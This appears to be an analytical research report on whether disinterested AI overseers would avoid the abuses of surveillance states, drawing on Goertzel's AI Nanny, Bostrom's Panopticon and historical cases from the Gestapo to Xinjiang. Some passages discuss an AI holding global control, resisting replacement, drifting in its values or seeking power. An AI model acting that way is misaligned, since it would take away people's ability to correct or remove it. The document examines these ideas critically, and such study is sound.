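# Would comprehensive monitoring by disinterested AI overseers avoid the abuses of surveillance states?

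## What is proposed, and what is claimed about the source of abuse?

Surveillance is the systematic watching of people in order to influence or control what they do. Most governments do some of it, such as tax audits and wiretaps under a judge's warrant. A surveillance state watches its population widely and uses what it learns to control them. The standard example is East Germany, whose Ministry for State Security (the Stasi) kept files on millions of citizens. People who object to new monitoring schemes often have something like it in mind.

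Watching a whole population used to take a very large human staff. AI systems can now transcribe speech, interpret video and read messages on a scale that no police force could afford to match with people, so a government could hand much of the watching to machines. Some people argue that surveillance becomes abusive mainly because the watchers want something from the people they watch, such as power, money, security or gratification. They conclude that an AI with no such wants could watch everything, or at least everything dangerous, without becoming a secret police. This report calls their argument the interest claim.

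The interest claim is one answer to a puzzle that a commenter raised under Steven Byrnes's (2023) post *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*. The commenter was surprised that people call it dystopian for human officials to supervise everyone's AI projects, but utopian for a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) to do the same, when it would apparently see all of everyone's data and be able to stop anyone from doing anything. One reply was that a superintelligence could spot a dangerous project from data that is already easy to get and then talk its builders out of it, so nobody would need an authoritarian regime. Another was that people might accept a ban from a superintelligence more readily than one from a president. Both replies depend on the superintelligence using its powers well, and the interest claim is meant to explain why it would.

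### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The boldest proposal of this kind came from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He worried that technology was letting small groups do more and more damage with less money and training, that regulators were too slow to keep up, and that no country would stop its own research while its rivals continued. He also thought nobody knew how to build an AI that could improve itself without limit and still reliably keep good goals. He thought a more modest machine was feasible within a couple of decades, and that it could keep the planet under control while people worked on the harder problem.

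Goertzel's AI nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. He would connect it to online and physical surveillance systems worldwide and give it control of a huge number of robots, along with robot factories, self-driving cars and home automation systems. Its programmers would fix its goals in advance. It should work to end disease and scarcity, and prevent any technology that threatens its ability to carry out its other goals. It should avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them beforehand. It should be open to the suggestion that it has misread its instructions, but strongly resist changing its goals or rapidly raising its own intelligence. Within 200 years, it should hand control to a more intelligent AI. A later journal version, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012),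 also considers a nanny that would hold off dramatically superhuman AI forever.

Goertzel does not expect such a machine to make itself a dictator and exploit everyone, because he considers the idea that power corrupts "a statement about human psychology, not a general law of intelligent systems". If engineers build an AI to pursue certain goals, he sees nothing that would push it towards selfish ones.

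The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already given the reasoning behind this in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). He argues that evolution favoured people who sincerely believed they would rule better than the current chiefs, but who used power for their own benefit once they had it. He attributes this unplanned corruption to a specific biological adaptation with its own circuits in the brain, and says that a Friendly AI spontaneously developing it would be like a computer starting to bleed. Yudkowsky is writing about ethics rather than surveillance, and his point is that humans should obey rules against seizing power even when seizing it looks justified, because their brains are bad judges of when it is. "Friendly AI" also means an AI whose designers have already succeeded in giving it good goals, so his argument doesn't help determine whether a particular machine has them.

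*Nanny AI*, a reference entry by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg, reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that programming a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems that stand in the way of a Friendly AI. If so, building a nanny first would gain little time for solving them.

Goertzel says less about the people who would build and launch the machine. He concedes to critics that the builders might secretly install an override that made it obey only them. He replies that other people who suspected an override would probably capture and torture the builders to get the password, and that an open, international and democratic project would make this kind of sabotage less likely. He answers only "Oops" to the worry that somebody might notice a fatal flaw just after launch, when nobody could undo the mistake. He calls the proposal odious in the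 way that government is odious, and asks readers for something better.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom started from a similar worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) and also arrived at comprehensive surveillance, which he worked out in much more detail. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls (beneficial technologies) and grey ones (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing grave crimes, and no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems.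 Human motives also vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes", a scenario in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 of today's eight billion people, would use such a weapon and that no threat of punishment would deter them. A state would therefore have to catch each of them during the preparations, which would require watching everybody.

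Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", named after the prison design in which inmates never know when a guard is looking. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a human "freedom officer" reviews it and decides what to do. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. The software blurs intimate body parts and can withhold names and faces until an investigation needs them. AI systems and other humans watch the officers to prevent abuse. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about US$140 per person per year, the world could monitor its entire population for less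 than 1 per cent of its output. He deliberately gave the tag an Orwellian name to remind readers of the full range of uses for such a system.

Bostrom's design, unlike Goertzel's, still includes human officers, and he does not assume that they will behave well. In a note he sketches an alternative that would spread the officers' power among many people. The software would send an anonymised feed to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities would see the identified version only if at least 10 of them voted for further investigation.

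He also lists dangers. Better social control could protect despots from rebellion. An intolerant majority could impose its views on every part of life, and anonymity would no longer protect people with unusual beliefs. People who think that everything they say is on the record might become guarded and conventional. If a harmful ideology or a special interest group captured a world government, political progress might end for good. Even an unused system is a risk, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", because somebody may later switch it on. To reduce this risk, he suggests "structured transparency", in which the system would run only with the permission of several independent parties and each decision-maker would see only the information they legitimately need. He leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this in practice.

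Few of these dangers depend on a corrupt officer at a screen. The despot and the intolerant majority stand above the officers and give them their orders, and guarded speech needs no villain at all. Bostrom even considers, in another note, a centralised AI police force that could suppress any resistance, and observes that it would remove a restraint on rulers willing to kill much of their own population. (He adds that such a ruler would often have less reason to kill, since the police force would keep him in power anyway.)

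Bostrom's paper describes what a general defence against black balls would require. He says that the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger surveillance and policing, and that the reason grows with the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not judge the overall balance, and he deliberately says little about the arguments on the other side, which he regards as well known. People often cite the paper as a case for mass surveillance, but he told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that it "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

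A third proposal again puts a machine in charge. Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, argues that the technologies that put great destructive power in private hands also weaken the state's ability to enforce its laws, so more state surveillance will not be enough. Torres thinks the only plausible escape is a single world order run by a friendly superintelligence. Torres's complaint is that states are too weak, while the interest claim is a complaint about what states want, and one could accept either without the other.

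### Who does the watching, and what they might want

Talk of "the watcher" conflates several roles. The *overseer* is the person or system that observes, judges what it sees, and reports or acts on it. The *principal* sets the overseer's rules, receives its reports and can change or replace it. An *informant* passes on information about other people, and an *enforcer* carries out the consequences. In a twentieth-century police state, the party leadership might set the priorities, a neighbour might write the report, a case officer might read it and the police might make the arrest.

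In the High-tech Panopticon, the tag replaces the informant, software and freedom officers share the overseer's job, police and drones enforce, and the state is still the principal. The AI Nanny is both overseer and enforcer. Its principal is harder to identify, because Goertzel wants nobody to be able to command it once it is running, but somebody has to write its goals first.

An *instrumental interest* is a reason to use or harm the people being watched as a means to something else. Some of these interests are private, as when an officer takes bribes, looks up a former lover, or invents a conspiracy to win promotion. Others are organisational. An agency needs a budget and a reputation, and a security agency with no enemies left has trouble defending either. Political interests concern keeping office and weakening rivals, and they may depend on how secure the office is. For instance, Seth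 Herd expects in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* that most people now in power would produce very good outcomes if they controlled a superintelligent AI.

The remaining kind of interest, a task interest, requires no greed or ambition. Any agent with a task has some reason to stay in operation, gather resources and clear away obstacles, which may include people, because otherwise it may fail at the task. Critics put a version of this to Goertzel, citing the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel replied that the argument applies to an AI competing with rough equals, which the nanny would not have. Yet he deliberately gave the nanny a task interest, because one of the goals he lists for it is to prevent technologies that would get in its way.

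A *disinterested* overseer is one with no stake of its own in what happens to the people it watches. It may still be inaccurate or harsh, and may be following somebody's orders.

### The harms in question

"Abuse" covers a good deal, and an overseer's lack of interests might remove some of it and leave the rest alone.

| Harm | What happens | Who might want it |
|---|---|---|
| Persecution of opponents | A government uses what it knows to jail, discredit or frighten its critics | The principal, for political reasons |
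| Private misuse | Someone with access stalks, blackmails or sells information | The overseer or an informant, for private reasons |
| Error | The system flags an innocent person or a harmless act (a *false positive*), and someone acts on it | Possibly nobody |
| Mission creep | Officials use the system for purposes beyond those that justified it | Agencies and politicians, or a public that finds it useful |
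| Chilling effects | People give up lawful speech, reading or association because someone may be watching | Possibly nobody, though some rulers welcome it |
| Entrenched power | Whoever controls the system becomes impossible to remove | The principal, or an overseer protecting its task |

The number of errors a monitoring system makes depends partly on the *base rate*, the share of monitored people who are doing what it is meant to detect. When that share is tiny, even a very accurate system can flag more innocent people than guilty ones.

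### The claim in steps

None of these writers sets out the interest claim in full. Goertzel and Yudkowsky supply the part about machines, and the rest has to come from a view about history and a view about what makes surveillance bad. Assembled, the argument goes like this:

1. Most of the abuse under surveillance has served the ends of the people who did the watching or commanded it.
2. An AI overseer would not have those ends.
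3. Nothing else about surveillance does comparable harm.
4. So comprehensive monitoring by AI would escape the abuse.

Historians can test the first step in the archives. It would be weakened if much of the harm came from plain mistakes, or from officials who gained nothing and sincerely thought they were protecting the public. Denunciations are an awkward case because a citizen who reports a neighbour over a private quarrel wants something, but is an informant rather than an overseer. Replacing the overseer with a machine would not end the quarrel.

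The second step is about AI systems, so the evidence would come from their behaviour. Signs that an AI resists replacement or favours its maker would count against this step, and so would *value drift*, a change over time in the goals an overseer in effect pursues, away from those its designers intended. Yudkowsky's comparison with a bleeding computer assumes a mind that does not inherit human dispositions. Developers now train AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing, so experiments would have to show which dispositions those systems pick up.

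Evidence against the third step would be serious harm where nobody had a bad motive, such as honest automated systems that accuse innocent people in large numbers, or people who stop reading about certain subjects although no official has ever misused a record. Fear can also lead to harm without bad motives. Bostrom expects that after "easy nukes" had ruined a few cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. Some philosophers would add *domination*, which means being subject to a power that could interfere with you at will, whether or not it ever does. If domination is a wrong in itself, a perfectly behaved overseer might still commit it.

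The conclusion can be false even if the second step is true. Suppose the overseer wants nothing and faithfully carries out the instructions of a principal who wants to stay in office. The first step includes the ends of the people who command the watching as a source of abuse, but the second removes only the overseer's. A defender therefore has to show either that the principal would also lack such ends or that something would stop the principal from acting on them. Cases in which persecution continued after officials automated the watching would show that the problem is real.

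A defender can also make the weaker claim that AI would commit fewer abuses than human officials watching the same people. This is much easier to support than the claim that AI would *avoid* the abuses of surveillance states, but it does not show that anyone should watch those people in the first place. Another option is to narrow the monitoring. A monitor might see a great deal but be able to release only a fixed kind of answer, such as yes or no to a single question, or it might watch only AI agents and the chips they run on. Looking only for "everything dangerous" does not narrow the monitoring in this way in Bostrom's design, because the software has to examine everybody's feed all day to find the dangerous part.

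## Whose interests drove the abuses of past surveillance states?

The first step of the interest claim is the historical claim that abuse mostly served the watchers or their commanders. The evidence comes from Nazi Germany, East Germany, the Soviet Union, the United States and the Chinese region of Xinjiang, and its quality varies widely. Historians can read the Gestapo's and the Stasi's own files, while outsiders know Xinjiang's system mainly from leaked documents, the accounts of people who left and a copy of a police app. In all five places, it is easier to establish who did something than why they did it.

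### The Gestapo

The Gestapo, Nazi Germany's secret police, was much smaller than it was reputed to be. In Prussia in 1935 it had one officer for every 25,000 people, according to Mallmann's *Social Penetration and Police Action*, and its Düsseldorf office complained that year that a lack of resources made successful work almost impossible. It therefore depended on other people for much of its information. Historians have tried to work out who these people were from the case files that survived the war. Gellately's *The Gestapo* (2015) counts about 70,000 such files in Düsseldorf, 19,000 in Würzburg and 12,000 in Speyer.

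Mann (1979), in *Politische Penetration und gesellschaftliche Reaktion*, sampled 825 cases from the Düsseldorf files. Denunciations, meaning voluntary reports from the public, started 213 of them (26 per cent), more than any other source. Other police and control bodies supplied 17 per cent, the Gestapo's own observations and regular informers 15 per cent, and statements under interrogation 13 per cent. Mann thought the true share of denunciations was at least a third, because local Nazi organisations often passed on what members of the public had told them, and many files opened with a stock phrase that hid the source of the information.

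He then sorted the 213 denunciations by motive. In 80 of them (37 per cent), the denouncer was trying to settle a private conflict, such as a quarrel between neighbours, a divorce, an inheritance or a business rivalry. In 50 (24 per cent), the motive seemed to be loyalty to the regime. The files gave no motive for the other 83. Among the cases with a known motive, about three in five were private. The true figure could be higher, since people with a grudge had good reason to hide it. But a convinced Nazi could also dislike his neighbour, and police files are poor evidence of which feeling came first.

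Some people used the Gestapo to pursue private interests. In July 1935 an anonymous caller told the Düsseldorf Gestapo that a building worker was hiding a communist leaflet. Officers found it in his sofa and arrested him and his wife. The caller was the wife's lover, who had written the leaflet and planted it to get rid of the husband. He had not expected the Gestapo to arrest her too, and called again to explain. A court later sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. In 1941 the director of a metals research institute accused one of his engineers of treason while the two were fighting over a patent. The Gestapo filled two volumes of more than 100 pages each before dropping the case, then wrote to the engineer that it had told various men he was cleared.

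The Gestapo's own officers got little out of denunciations made for private reasons. Mann found many furious notes in the files about time wasted on domestic disputes. In 1934 the interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, told state governments to stamp out informing. In September 1939 Reinhard Heydrich, who ran the security police, threatened malicious denouncers with concentration camps, and in 1941 a circular told officers to check the motives of anyone who reported a husband or wife. The Gestapo still arrested a quarter of the people denounced for private reasons and held them for three days on average. Gellately explains that the regime wanted to control so much of people's lives that it preferred too many tips to too few.

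One advantage of automated watching is that an AI overseer that saw everything would need far fewer tips. A camera in the building worker's flat would have recorded the lover hiding the leaflet. But the lover planted it only because the state jailed people for owning one.

Dörner (2001), in *NS-Herrschaft und Denunziation*, argues against historians who describe Nazi Germany as a society that policed itself. The regime made ordinary remarks a crime, so gossip could be used as evidence, and denunciations for those remarks stopped as soon as the regime fell. In 1937 the Gestapo recorded 17,168 reports under the "treachery" law, which punished critical talk about the state and the party. Dörner reasons that hundreds of thousands of punishable remarks must have gone unreported that year, and that most witnesses therefore kept quiet. Once a report came in, the Gestapo decided whether to drop it,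 pass it to a court or send the accused to a camp. Relative to their numbers, people from communist and Catholic circles were accused more often and Nazi Party members less often.

How much the Gestapo relied on denunciations depended on the offence. Mallmann reports that denunciations started between 55 and 80 per cent of cases in several regions under the treachery law, the ban on foreign radio, and the laws against sexual and social contact with Jews and foreigners. In Würzburg they started 57 per cent of "race defilement" cases, according to Lessmann's (1991) review *Robert Gellately, The Gestapo and German Society*. These offences all happened in private, where only an acquaintance was likely to notice. Gellately's later book *Backing Hitler* drew on 670 similar files from three parts of Germany and again found that more than half began with a denunciation.

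Johnson (2002), in *Hitler's Willing Backers*, objects that this selection makes the police look more passive than they were. Cases against Communists, clergy and Jehovah's Witnesses seldom began with a denunciation, and often involved police spies and confessions under torture. The Gestapo also did not need denouncers to send tens of thousands of Jewish men to concentration camps after the pogrom of November 1938, or to deport tens of thousands more Jewish men, women and children to their deaths. Mallmann agrees that denunciations could not expose an organised resistance, so the Gestapo recruited informers inside it, many of them Communists who agreed to inform to get out of detention. Most of the Catholic priests who informed, by contrast, volunteered out of patriotism or sympathy with the regime.

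Johnson studied more than 1,100 case files from Cologne, Krefeld and Bergheim. According to the Washington Examiner's review *Germany and the Jews*, he estimated that the Gestapo investigated only about 1 per cent of non-Jewish Germans for any reason, and that most investigations of ordinary Germans ended with a warning. *Gender, race and the Gestapo*, an article from the same project, finds that Jewish men and women, by contrast, suffered ruthless punishment for even the most minor infractions.

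One of Mallmann's cases shows how personal and government motives combined. A Frankfurt judge had become friends with two Jewish girls, and his jealous wife urged the Gestapo to send them to the east so that he could no longer see them. No official register listed the girls as Jewish. The Gestapo put them on the next transport. Her jealousy led the Gestapo to the girls, but the government had arranged the transports for its own reasons.

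Those reasons are hard to reduce to a desire for gain. Werner Best, a senior Gestapo lawyer, wrote in 1937 that the state had to treat any deviation from Nazi ideas as a disease in the body of the nation. Many officials also profited. Cary (2002), in *Antisemitism, Everyday Life, and the Devastation of Public Morals in Nazi Germany*, cites the historian Marion Kaplan's account of officials taking valuables while Jewish families packed to emigrate. But if the regime's main concern was money or security, it is hard to explain why it killed people who posed no threat while it needed trains and workers for the war.

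### The Stasi

By 1988, East Germany's Stasi employed 91,015 people full time and had 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to the BStU, the German agency that kept its files. East Germany had under 17 million people, so the Stasi had about one full-time employee for every 180 of them. Cary cites an estimate that the Gestapo had around 7,000 officials in 1937, in a country roughly five times as large.

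The Stasi's main victims were people the ruling Socialist Unity Party saw as a political danger, among them dissident writers, church peace groups and citizens who applied to leave. In the 1950s the Stasi arrested many such people. By the 1970s the party wanted diplomatic recognition and Western credit, which made political trials embarrassing. The ministry's Directive 1/76, from January 1976, set out an alternative called *Zersetzung*, or decomposition. Officers were to destroy a target's reputation by mixing true facts with believable lies, arrange failures at work and in private life, and make the members of a group distrust one another. In practice an officer might send anonymous letters about an affair that never happened, or spread a rumour that a dissident was a Stasi informer. Victims often could not tell that the state was behind their troubles.

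The Stasi used decomposition, its covert harassment of dissidents, to serve the ruling party rather than the private interests of its officers. Officers wrote a plan for each target, and their superiors approved it. The Stasi called itself the party's shield and sword, and decomposition protected the party's hold on power with less diplomatic damage than prison. A conscientious officer who took no bribes and held no grudges would have carried out these plans more reliably than a corrupt one.

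The ministry's officers gained status, security and pay well above the average wage from their work. They also thought of themselves as "Chekists", after the secret police that Lenin's government founded in 1917, and the ministry named its guards regiment after that agency's first head. This pride is some evidence that they believed in the cause, although ambitious officers had good reason to display it either way.

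Informants are a better test, because most of them earned little. The historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs, who studied the Stasi's guidelines and records on recruitment, found that political conviction was the most common basis for it, and that blackmail was comparatively rare. Some informants wanted help with a career or permission to travel. The officers who wrote the files, however, preferred to record that a recruit had acted from conviction, since that reflected well on their work. Former informants who spoke after 1990 had the opposite reason to remember being pressed. The proportions are therefore uncertain, but nobody has shown that greed or spite explains most of the informing. (Economists have since measured lasting damage in the districts where informants were most numerous, whatever their motives were.)

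### The Soviet mass operations of 1937–38

On 30 July 1937 Nikolai Ezhov, head of the Soviet secret police (the NKVD), signed Operational Order No. 00447. According to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Mass Repressions*, its targets included former kulaks (peasants whom the state had dispossessed as too rich), church activists, former members of opposition parties and ordinary criminals. The order divided them into two categories. The NKVD would shoot those in the first and send those in the second to camps or prisons for eight to ten years. Ezhov's *Operational Order* (1937) describes the second group as less active but still hostile. In each region a *troika*, a panel of three officials, would decide the cases in brief proceedings.

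The order gave each region one quota for executions and another for imprisonment. The national totals were 75,950 people to shoot and 193,000 to imprison within four months. Gregory calculates in *Lenin's Brain* that this required 883 executions every working day. The operation lasted sixteen months instead. By its end the troikas had sentenced 767,000 people, and the NKVD had shot 387,000 of them, according to The Dmitriev Affair's *Yezhov's initial quotas for 1st and 2nd category arrests, July 1937*. That is five times the original quota for executions and about twice the original quota for imprisonment.

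Much of the increase began with repeated requests from regional party and NKVD officials. The quotas were officially upper limits, and a region needed Moscow's permission to exceed them. On 31 January 1938 the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, approved further quotas and set new deadlines, in a decision reproduced in the Bukovsky Archive's *31 January 1938* (2017). The Ukrainian NKVD still asked for more in February, as did Omsk in May and Belorussia in July, according to the Bukovsky Archive's *KILLING QUOTA* (2016). The Ukrainian request came directly from the organisation that arrested, investigated, tried and condemned the victims. Regional officials had also helped to choose the target groups and the size of the first quotas, according to *Regional influences on the formulation and implementation of NKVD Order 00447* (2010).

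One likely reason is fear. An official who found few enemies in his region could be suspected of protecting them, and the NKVD was arresting its own people throughout the operation. Ezhov's predecessor, Genrikh Yagoda, was shot in March 1938, and Ezhov himself in February 1940. Officers also wanted to advance their careers, and regions competed over their results. Fabricating a conspiracy helped an officer meet these pressures, because its supposed members could each be tortured into naming more people to arrest the following week.

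The best evidence of personal motives comes from trials that Stalin's government held between 1939 and 1941, when it blamed the excesses on some of the officers who had carried them out. The historian Lynne Viola studied these trials in Ukraine. The defendants said that they had obeyed orders and feared arrest, and some insisted that they had believed the enemies they were hunting were real. Some of the files also show officers stealing the money and clothes of people they had shot. The defendants were on trial for their lives and had reason to say whatever might save them, so the records are stronger evidence of the thefts than of the fear or the belief.

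Stalin himself had already defeated the organised opposition inside the party. Many historians think he expected a war and wanted to remove anyone who might support an invader. If so, the operation was a precaution against a mostly imaginary threat, and he was protecting his power, though he may also have sincerely believed in the danger. The two motives are not distinct in his private papers, and he may not have distinguished between them himself.

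The quotas are especially relevant to the interest claim because much of the pressure on officers came from concern for themselves. An AI overseer with no fear of arrest would not have needed to invent conspiracies to survive, and could have reported honestly that a region contained very few rebels. But Order 00447 required the NKVD to target people in certain social categories, whether or not they were rebels. Many of them were already in police registers, so a disinterested overseer with access to those registers could have filled the original quotas quickly.

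### The FBI and the NSA

The United States was not a surveillance state in the sense that East Germany was, and its courts, press and Congress eventually exposed much of what its agencies did. It is a useful case because an official inquiry could question the watchers under oath. In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee under Frank Church examined COINTELPRO, a set of secret programmes that the FBI ran from 1956 to 1971 to disrupt the Communist Party, the Socialist Workers Party, white supremacist groups, Black political organisations and the student left. The committee counted 2,370 actions that the FBI had approved. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, contacted employers to get people fired, and tried to provoke violence between the Black Panthers and a Chicago gang. These tactics closely resembled decomposition, although the American programmes were much smaller.

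The best-documented victim in the committee's findings was Martin Luther King. The FBI first justified watching him by saying it suspected one of his advisers of communist ties. It tapped his phones with the approval of the attorney general, Robert Kennedy, and hid microphones in his hotel rooms. In November 1964, shortly before King went to Oslo to collect the Nobel Peace Prize, the FBI sent him a tape from those rooms with an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself.

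J. Edgar Hoover, who had run the FBI since 1924, hated Martin Luther King Jr., who had criticised the bureau in public, but Hoover's dislike doesn't explain why his subordinates went along. In August 1963 the FBI's Domestic Intelligence Division reported to him that the Communist Party had very little influence on the civil rights movement. Hoover sarcastically rejected the report. Within days the division's head, William Sullivan, wrote that Hoover was right and that King was the most dangerous Black leader in the country. Sullivan later told the Church Committee that he and his colleagues had not believed this and had given in to keep their jobs. He had fallen out with Hoover by the time he testified, but the surviving memos clearly show the reversal.

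Presidents used the FBI as well. The committee found that administrations of both parties, from Franklin Roosevelt's to Richard Nixon's, had asked the FBI for political information. It also found that a special FBI squad sent Lyndon Johnson's White House reports on civil rights activists at the 1964 Democratic convention. Many FBI officials seem to have thought they were defending the country from subversion. Sullivan testified that he never heard anyone ask whether the programmes were lawful or ethical.

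The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, provides clearer examples of private misuse. Its staff jokingly call looking up a partner or an ex "LOVEINT", after official terms such as SIGINT (signals intelligence). In September 2013 the agency's inspector general, George Ellard, told Senator Charles Grassley that investigators had confirmed 12 cases of deliberate misuse since the start of 2003. Most involved lovers or spouses. One man searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access, and said he had wanted to practise. Twelve is a tiny number for an agency with tens of thousands of employees, but it includes only the cases the NSA discovered, several of them because the employee confessed.

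The FBI's improper searches of *Section 702* data were far more numerous, but there is much less evidence of what motivated them. This legal provision lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The database also holds messages from Americans who wrote to those foreigners, and FBI staff may search it for an American only if they can reasonably expect to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. A court opinion from April 2022, released in 2023, described more than 278,000 improper searches. They covered crime victims, suspected participants in the Capitol attack, and 133 people arrested in connection with the protests over George Floyd's murder. One analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign on the theory that foreigners were trying to influence it. The Justice Department found a sufficient foreign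 connection for eight of the names.

A few of these searches, such as the one involving the candidate, look political, but most were probably mistakes. The FBI's software included Section 702 data in ordinary searches unless the user opted out, and many staff misunderstood the legal standard. The bureau reversed the default in 2021. According to the intelligence agencies' transparency report, its searches for Americans then fell from nearly three million in the year to November 2021 to about 119,000 the next year, although a single huge batch of cybersecurity searches had inflated the earlier total. If changing a default setting prevented many of the violations, the staff responsible probably didn't want much from the people they searched for.

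### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

In Xinjiang, in north-western China, software called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform already does part of an overseer's job by gathering data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and official home visits, and sending police the names of people to investigate. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a copy of the mobile app officials used to access the platform. Officials had to use it to record details as small as a person's blood type and the colour of their car. The app listed 36 types of people for attention and treated 51 network tools, including WhatsApp and many VPNs, as suspicious. It also flagged behaviour such as using too much electricity, avoiding the front door, having little to do with neighbours, and collecting money for a mosque "with enthusiasm".

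Human Rights Watch found that much of the app's logic was simple. For example, it could prompt an official to find out why someone was driving another person's car or using a phone registered in another name. Party and police officials had chosen the criteria, and they treated ordinary religious and private behaviour as a warning of terrorism. The software itself had no hostility towards Uyghurs, the mostly Muslim people who are the main target of the campaign in Xinjiang, and nothing to gain from their detention.

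The China Cables, classified papers that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, show how officials used the platform. According to one bulletin, it flagged 24,412 "suspicious" people in four southern prefectures in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's term for the internment camps, and put 706 in criminal detention. According to another bulletin, the platform had identified more than 1.8 million people in the region who used a file-sharing app called Zapya. Officials ordered police to investigate 40,557 of them one by one and to send anyone they could not clear to a camp.

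Human officials still made the arrests, and they were under pressure too. The app scored them on how well they did their tasks, and local police told Radio Free Asia that their superiors had given them detention quotas. The *New York Times*, which obtained a separate set of internal papers in 2019, reported that the party had opened more than 12,000 investigations into members in Xinjiang in 2017 for failures in the fight against separatism. The party prosecuted one county leader, Wang Yongzhi, who had quietly released more than 7,000 camp inmates. In his confession, Wang mentioned that the mass detentions would make it harder to meet the economic targets on which his promotion depended, so self-interest was part of why he released them.

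The Chinese government says the camps were vocational centres and that its policies ended a series of terrorist attacks, and it has called the leaked documents fabrications. Attacks did occur, including one in 2014 in which assailants with knives killed 31 people at Kunming railway station. China's leaders may sincerely believe that mass detention prevented more attacks, or they may want tighter control of a strategically important border region, or both. Nobody outside the leadership has the records that would show which.

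### Did terror outlive its use?

The interest claim would face a different problem if the worst abuses had served nobody's purpose. The political theorist Hannah Arendt argued something close to this in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). In her account, an ordinary tyrant terrorises his opponents and can relax once he has beaten them, whereas totalitarian terror grows after the opposition has gone. It is directed at what she called "objective enemies", people the regime sets out to destroy on ideological grounds, regardless of what they have done or intend to do. She thought the camps made no economic sense and that it was a mistake to look for a practical motive behind them.

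The timing of the Soviet terror supports her. Stalin had crushed organised opposition well before July 1937, and Order 00447 targeted people largely by category and quota. The murder of the Jews supports her even more strongly. Economists often model repression as a way for a ruler to stay in office, and it is difficult to see how these killings served that purpose.

Other facts fit her account badly. Stalin ended the mass operations in November 1938 with a short decree, and the troikas stopped work. His ability to end the terror this way suggests that he was using it, even if the danger he was using it against existed mainly in his mind. Johnson's files show that the Gestapo let most ordinary Germans off with a warning, which suggests that it had definite aims. The Stasi kept growing although East Germany's opposition stayed small, but it also replaced arrests with decomposition when arrests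 caused the state too many problems. Its growth needs no special theory, since most agencies will expand if they continue to be funded.

So Arendt was wrong if she meant that terror in these states served nobody's purposes, but right that it did not depend on a real threat or a practical benefit. This matters for the interest claim because a leader who thinks a group is a disease wants it gone as an end in itself. A defender could widen the claim to count such convictions as interests. History would then support the first step very well, but the second step would be harder to defend, because a principal can write a conviction into an overseer's instructions. Officials in Xinjiang did this when they told an app what a suspicious person looks like.

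If a disinterested AI had replaced the human overseers in each case, but the same people had given the orders, the NSA employee's former girlfriend would have kept her privacy. The FBI's analysis would not have been done by people afraid that Hoover would fire them. NKVD officers would not have asked for higher quotas to save themselves, which might have spared a very large number of people. Stalin's original quotas, the deportation of the Jews, decomposition and the Xinjiang criteria would have remained, because they came from the people giving the orders. The table below sorts the main harms by the motive that best explains them, though several belong in more than one row.

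| Motive | Harms it helps to explain | What can be known about it |
|---|---|---|
| Private interest | Denunciations over lovers, quarrels and patents; NSA staff looking up partners; thefts by NKVD officers and Nazi officials | Often clear in a single case. Mann's files gave no motive for 39 per cent of denunciations, and the NSA's 12 cases are only the ones it found |
| Organisational interest | Requests for larger Soviet quotas; FBI analysts reversing their view of King; detentions to meet local targets in Xinjiang | Fear and ambition rarely appear in official papers, and much of the testimony came from men defending themselves |
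| Political interest | Stasi decomposition; White House use of the FBI; probably part of the Soviet terror and the Xinjiang campaign | Well documented in East Germany and the United States. Stalin's and the Chinese leaders' reasons remain partly a matter of inference |
| Sincere belief | The deportation and murder of the Jews; much Stasi informing; parts of COINTELPRO | Strong as an explanation of policy, weak for individuals, who had reasons to profess belief at the time and to deny it later |
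| None apparent | Many of the FBI's improper Section 702 searches | Inferred from the default setting and misunderstood rules. A few searches may have had motives that nobody recorded |

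## If the watcher wants nothing, whose purposes does it serve?

A disinterested overseer still works for somebody. In the surveillance states of the last century, a ruler or ruling party usually chose the targets. Economists and political scientists who have studied secret police find that human watchers cause rulers a good deal of trouble, so replacing them with machines could help the ruler as well as the people he watches.

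### What rulers want from a secret police

The economist Ronald Wintrobe describes the "dictator's dilemma" in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). People who fear a ruler have good reason to hide what they think of him, so the more he frightens them, the less he can tell whether their support is real. Wintrobe's dictator stays in office by repressing people and buying loyalty with jobs, contracts and favours. Both are expensive, and a ruler who can't tell his friends from his enemies will waste a lot of money on the wrong people.

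Rulers who are being misled can turn to spies, but frightened spies mislead them too, as the NKVD's officers did. A disinterested AI overseer would report honestly, which is a real advantage, but the ruler would be the first to benefit.

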